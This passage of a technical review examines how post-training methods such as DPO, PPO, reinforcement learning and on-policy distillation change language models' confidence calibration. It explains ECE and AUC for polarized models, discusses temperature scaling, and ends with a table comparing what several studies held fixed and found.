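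Mistral's models, which made up two of the five pairs, were a notable exception to the polarization. The exception doesn't extend to every model built on a Mistral base. Zephyr became much more confident after DPO, and in *Mind the Gap* the tuned Mistral 7B v0.3 had a far higher ECE than its base model. The newer Mistral models probably differ because of how the company tuned them, but Mistral has not published enough about its training for outsiders to check. Reasoning models also differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarized, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability over several options and were calibrated about as well as base models or better.

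For reasoning models, the comparison also depends on where the evaluator reads the confidence, so a ranking of training methods at one position may not hold at another, even if everything else matches. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation (in which a teacher model guides the student on text the student has written) by measuring confidence before, during and after the reasoning. The reinforcement learning model was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. With on-policy distillation, confidence could become higher on wrong chains of reasoning than on correct ones later on.

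### Low ECE in a polarized model

A completely polarized model gives every top answer a probability of 1, so its ECE on those answers is 1 minus its accuracy. If it gets 97% right on an easy test and 45% right on a hard one, its ECE is 0.03 on the first and 0.55 on the second. Its confidence is equally uninformative on both tests, with an AUC of 0.5, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

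Test difficulty can therefore determine how harmful tuning appears. If the base model were perfectly calibrated on both tests, the same polarization would appear to raise ECE by 0.03 on the easy test and by 0.55 on the hard one. Müller and colleagues found a higher ECE on GPQA and GSM8K than on MMLU, and suggest that token probabilities become unreliable when a question requires several steps of reasoning. For polarized models, lower accuracy alone would produce the same pattern. The researchers recognize that accuracy largely determines ECE in these models, so they publish calibration plots that show how many answers fall in each bin.

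They also argue that temperature scaling can't repair polarization, because the logit gaps are so large that the differences between them are mostly noise. They did not test this, and it need not be true of every model whose confidences are all close to 1. If a model choosing between two options gives its right answers a confidence of 0.9999 and its wrong answers 0.99, a temperature of 5 turns these into 0.86 and 0.71, which a person could use to decide which answers to check. Confidence can't help separate right answers from wrong ones only when both have the same distribution of confidence. An evaluator can test for this by computing AUC from unrounded log-probabilities, which keep differences that disappear when a program rounds both values to 1.

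### What each study held fixed

The studies below differ in how well they separate the effects of training from those of extraction. Public checkpoints usually differ in several respects at once, so researchers can control the comparison more closely when they train the models themselves.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, public checkpoints | Plain prompt, bracketed letters, no worked examples | Training stage | Confidence rose at both stages in AlpacaFarm, but only with DPO in Zephyr |
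| He and colleagues, own training | Base model, toy task, MMLU test | Training on format, choice or both | Training on the choice caused overconfidence, and training on the format did not |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 7B, test tasks | Instruction data, LoRA or full training, PPO | Instruction tuning worsened calibration, and PPO with LoRA added no significant harm |
| *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* | Supervised starting model, normalized letters | Preference objective | Ordinary DPO worsened calibration, and a higher global temperature improved it |
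| *Know When You're Wrong* | Tuned starting model, training data | Supervised training, DPO or GRPO | Only supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence |
| Huang and colleagues, comparison of prompts | Questions, geometric mean as confidence | Tuning, then the prompt | Both increased high-confidence errors |
| Müller and colleagues | One prompt, three worked examples, normalized letters | Base, instruction-tuned or reasoning model | Many tuned models were polarized, with Mistral's as an exception |
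| *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* | Three reading points for every model | Training method | Calibration depended on both the method and the reading point |
| Leng and colleagues | Prompt asking for confidence from 0 to 10 | Before or after PPO or DPO | Stated confidence was higher after preference training |
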